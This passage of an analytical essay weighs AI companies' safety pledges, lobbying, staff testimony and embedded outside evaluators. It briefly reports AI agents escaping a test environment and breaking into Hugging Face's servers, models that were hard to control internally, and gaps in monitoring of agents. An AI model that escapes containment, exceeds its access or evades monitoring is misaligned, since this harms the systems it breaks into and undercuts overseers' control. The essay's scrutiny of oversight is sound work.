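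Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the narrower California bill that did become law. Anthropic gave up little by supporting it, because the company already published the kind of safety framework that the law requires.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against state-by-state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's is about Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic's lobbying has matched its warnings more closely than OpenAI's has matched its own.

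### Promises that depend on a finding

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or delay a release if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Like DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs, this was a promise to give up business if certain evidence appeared. Anthropic was more precise than DuPont about what would count, such as evidence that a model could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon. But Anthropic would run the tests and judge the results itself.

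The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. This cautious choice was somewhat expensive and inconvenient for the company, though far less so than a pause would have been.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer commits it to stop on its own whenever its safety measures fall short. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that some of the strongest protections were beyond any single company. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models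 and a plan for improving safety.

The argument about competitors may be right, and a company that cared a great deal about safety could sincerely believe it. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and any company with a rival can make the same argument whenever stopping would hurt its business. The old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even then. A company that had made the promise only to win trust would also have weakened it as it became harder to keep.

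Anthropic changed its promise openly, whereas DuPont kept the wording of its own and interpreted it narrowly. Anthropic has also asked for a law that would bind both it and its competitors and would include a power to block Anthropic's own training runs. DuPont eventually backed binding rules too, but it expected to profit from them. Anthropic might gain from rules that slow its rivals, so the best test will be whether it still supports a bill that would burden it more than them.

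OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, so outsiders should learn of it. But they would still have to rely on OpenAI's tests, or get their own access to the models, to know how dangerous the models were by then.

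## What AI company staff and outside evaluators say about the research

A company's employees may know which studies it dropped and which ones a manager talked somebody out of starting, neither of which its published papers can show. The public learned such things about tobacco and social media companies mostly from leaks and lawsuits, sometimes decades later, but staff at AI companies have described them to reporters within months. Since autumn 2026, AI companies have also begun to let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees.

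### What staff have to gain and lose

Almost everyone who can testify about an AI company has a stake in it. Dismissed employees have reputations to repair. Current employees may be loyal to their colleagues, and many stand to make money if the company does well. Sun (2026) reports in the *New York Times* essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that in 2025 OpenAI removed a cap on investors' and employees' returns of 100 times their investment. Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars to nonprofits, so even people who plan to give their wealth away need the company to succeed.

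These interests mostly push current staff towards praise or silence, so their criticism is better evidence than their praise. Sun found that people in the industry were gloomier about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". A reader who ignored all anonymous sources would therefore get mostly optimistic accounts.

But when witnesses are anonymous, readers usually can't tell whether they saw something themselves or heard about it from someone else, though the reporter may know. Suppose a witness is twice as likely to say that a company buried a study if it did than if it didn't. Four such witnesses who each saw it happen would multiply the odds that it did by 16, while four who all heard about it from the same colleague would only double them.

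### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. WIRED relied on four anonymous sources, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, quit in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish good research there. The sources said his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and working as a de facto advocacy arm for the company.

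That complaint grew stronger as others repeated it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes the team as already "pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm". Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, so the public knows the message only from people who read it. Cunningham did give up a job at OpenAI, which suggests the complaint was sincere, and then went to work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

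The best evidence in WIRED's account is a memo by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, because WIRED obtained a copy. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should "build the solutions" to problems with AI as well as raise them. He denied wanting to avoid hard subjects, and argued that people expect a company that releases AI to take responsibility for its effects. This is a good argument for working on solutions but not for publishing less, since OpenAI could release a worrying forecast of job losses while it worked on a response.

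OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope. It does list outside economists, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, who work with the team part-time and lead their own projects. But the reply doesn't really answer the charge, because a team can grow and still publish fewer unwelcome findings.

The team's place in the company is also a problem, because an economist whose boss is trying to win over legislators can tell which findings will be welcome without being told. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control. The executive director of the tobacco industry's research committee also came from a public relations firm. Anthropic, by contrast, put its societal impacts team and its policy staff under different heads.

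Complaints about publishing at OpenAI predate this arrangement. Miles Brundage, who led its work on preparing for very capable AI, resigned in October 2024 and said the publishing constraints had "become too much". He explained this fairly mildly, saying that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its research from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Altman's criticism came before Lehane joined in April 2024, so Lehane can't be the whole explanation.

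### The studies that Lehane allegedly sidelined

In an essay of April 30, 2026, Sun cited multiple unnamed sources and wrote that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results. The projects concerned AI's effects on the environment, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. One employee who had worked with Lehane said, also anonymously, that Lehane refused to release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

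Lehane responded on the record, telling Sun that he wanted the economists on his team to inform policy instead of doing "niche" academic research. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said.

Later commentary made the charge harsher. In *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, Saunders wrote that Lehane had "killed or sidelined" the projects, and inferred that OpenAI had produced long-run forecasts and then withheld them. Sun's wording doesn't establish that. A manager who gives a proposal low priority may be right or wrong about its value, but withholding a finished study after reading the results is selective disclosure. Sun's account doesn't show which happened to any of the five projects.

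Saunders is right, though, that Lehane did not deny setting some research aside. Lehane's explanation is more convincing for some of the projects than for others. Long-run forecasts about a new technology are speculative, and an applied team could sensibly leave them to universities. But what ChatGPT tells people who are choosing a career is a very applied question, and only OpenAI has the data to answer it properly. If Lehane just disliked niche research, he would presumably also have turned down niche projects likely to flatter the company. Someone with access to the full list of proposals could check this.

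The rule that the employee attributed to Lehane would be reasonable in fields such as software security, where companies often keep a flaw quiet until they have fixed it because attackers could use the information. A study of how men and women use ChatGPT doesn't carry that risk. The rule would also delay news of the most serious problems longest, since those tend to be the ones that nobody knows how to solve.

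OpenAI does discuss job losses publicly. Five days before Sun's essay appeared, its global affairs department published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which explains that AI can take over many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. The same month, the company released a policy paper proposing a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund. These publications count against the claim that OpenAI suppresses everything unpleasant, but they fit the employee's account, because OpenAI was discussing the problem alongside proposed solutions.

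Sun thought Anthropic's researchers seemed less afraid to publish bad news, and pointed to their papers on users who regretted following Claude's advice and on programmers who learned less when they used AI. But outsiders can't see what research Anthropic dropped. If its staff have complained less, they may have less to complain about or be more loyal.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead a programme on making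 the case that models are safe.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but did not say publicly what any of them had done.

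Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Forlini and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) report details that the three added on social media.

| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact and tried to follow the policies as they stood |
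| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to end her access, and reported the accident within minutes |

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the employees or OpenAI is right. The employees' account is more detailed, but they had lost their jobs and naturally wanted to defend themselves. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator. It may have good reasons not to publish personnel files. METR might know whether Korbak's messages were unusual, but it declined to comment on the firings.

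Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the unprecedented investigation, so someone could follow the team's custom and still break a written rule. A company that wanted safety staff to keep talking to outsiders would probably clarify such a rule before dismissing anyone over it, unless the breach was serious.

The letter also includes some praise for OpenAI. The three write that, until the week they lost their jobs, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and they count the company's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. Since they had good reason to criticise OpenAI, this praise is more convincing than the same words from its press office.

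The dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their firings to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. A research leader at OpenAI wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and in November it announced a new agreement with METR. That should ease the fear of a complete break, though by then OpenAI was under so much scrutiny that dropping METR would have been embarrassing. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. This is harder to check because it depends on what those colleagues believe about the firings, whatever the real reason was.

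### What staff fear about unreleased models

The week before the letter appeared, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers organising inside OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some staff thought their companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

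Mills had more than two dozen sources, many more than WIRED had for its story about the economists. But they were a small part of two large companies, and the most worried may have been the most willing to talk. A July 2026 open letter calling for slower development is a better guide to how common such worries are, because outsiders can count the signatures. According to Korbak and colleagues, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed it, including 394 at OpenAI.

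In response to Mills's report, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back. So neither company dismissed the concern, but they didn't commit to stopping.

Holding back a finished model would cost a company sales, so it would be some evidence of concern. But the company gives up less than it appears to if its own engineers can still use the model to build the next one, and it also avoids lawsuits over any harm to customers. Anthropic's answer on this point seems right. A company that feared what its model might do would need to limit its own use as well as its customers'.

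### Whether research changed a product

Insiders have said much more about research that their companies held back than about research that led their companies to act. OpenAI itself describes changes to ChatGPT that followed from its findings, such as adding emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025. But no employee seems to have publicly described how a study of harm to users delayed a release or led the company to overrule a product team.

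The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* explains how OpenAI's first study of users' emotions began. In 2024, outside testers tried a new voice that sighed and paused for breath. They thanked the chatbot more often, and when the testing ended they told it, "I'll miss you." OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with MIT on a month-long experiment, published the next spring. The researchers took a warning sign seriously, but their research also covered people who were already using the voice feature, so OpenAI had not waited for the results before releasing it.

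Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that read disturbing conversations and could not keep up with the messages it had to review. If that is accurate, it may be better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than a dispute over one paper, because hiring more reviewers is a fairly simple way to spend money on a known problem.

The lack of success stories is only weak evidence that research changes nothing. Reporters look for conflict, satisfied employees have little reason to leak, and confidentiality rules may stop them from describing a product their company cancelled. Outsiders also can't always tell a delay for safety from any other delay. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the date of a finding, the product it affected and the decision that followed, perhaps after a year or two to avoid helping competitors.

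### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators avoid some of the problems with staff testimony, because they can speak under their own names and need not own shares in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees embedded access and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of those systems.

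| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Embedded, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

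Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. METR's staff also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

This access has already revealed details missing from a company's public statement. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of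 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was defensible, and the gap is much smaller than the one between Exxon's science and ExxonMobil's advertisements. But METR was able to compare the private and public statements within three months, while historians had to wait decades to do the same for Exxon and ExxonMobil.

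Readers still had to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible for a report on how to speed up AI research, but would be much less plausible for a report on suicidal users.

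### When a favourable report means something

In the table, each assessor gives a good verdict to 90% of companies that handle a risk well and to 30% of those that handle it badly, and assessors judge independently of each other. These percentages are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of this good news if the company handles the risk well | Chance if it handles the risk badly | Good news multiplies the odds by |
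|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor publishes whatever it finds | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| One assessor, but the company can quietly make half of all bad verdicts look good | 95% | 65% | About 1.5 |
| Four assessors, but the company releases only one good verdict | Over 99% | 76% | About 1.3 |
| Four assessors all publish, and all are favourable | 66% | 0.8% | 81 |

Hiring four assessors is therefore very informative if all four can publish, but nearly useless if the company can choose which reports to release. The real figure would be far lower than 81, because assessors see much of the same evidence and may share the same blind spots. OpenAI's terms are closer to the last row, since each assessor publishes independently. But a long delay to an unfavourable report would leave readers with only the favourable ones in the meantime, so any delay needs a fixed limit.

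Redaction does less damage if the evaluator can disclose that it happened. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the conclusion depends on evidence they can't check.

A favourable report also covers only the questions the evaluator asked. METR concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI, so a parent would learn very little from its approval about whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager. Its approval also wouldn't show whether OpenAI dropped a study of career advice. An evaluator with access to the list of rejected research proposals might find that out quite quickly, if the agreed scope allowed it.

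An assessor may go easy on a company that pays it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. As a nonprofit, METR can probably meet that standard more easily than Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic and might want other work from it. The same concern would apply to any assessor that came to rely on OpenAI for much of its income.

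Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent even without such payments. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. The point is fair, although few people have the skills for this work and most of them know each other. METR has also published findings unwelcome to the companies it examines. In October 2026 it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

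Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank can't dismiss its government examiner, and a court order protects the auditor in Meta's settlement. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody makes a threat. A contract could reduce this problem by fixing the evaluator's term and letting it publish the circumstances if the company ended the arrangement early.
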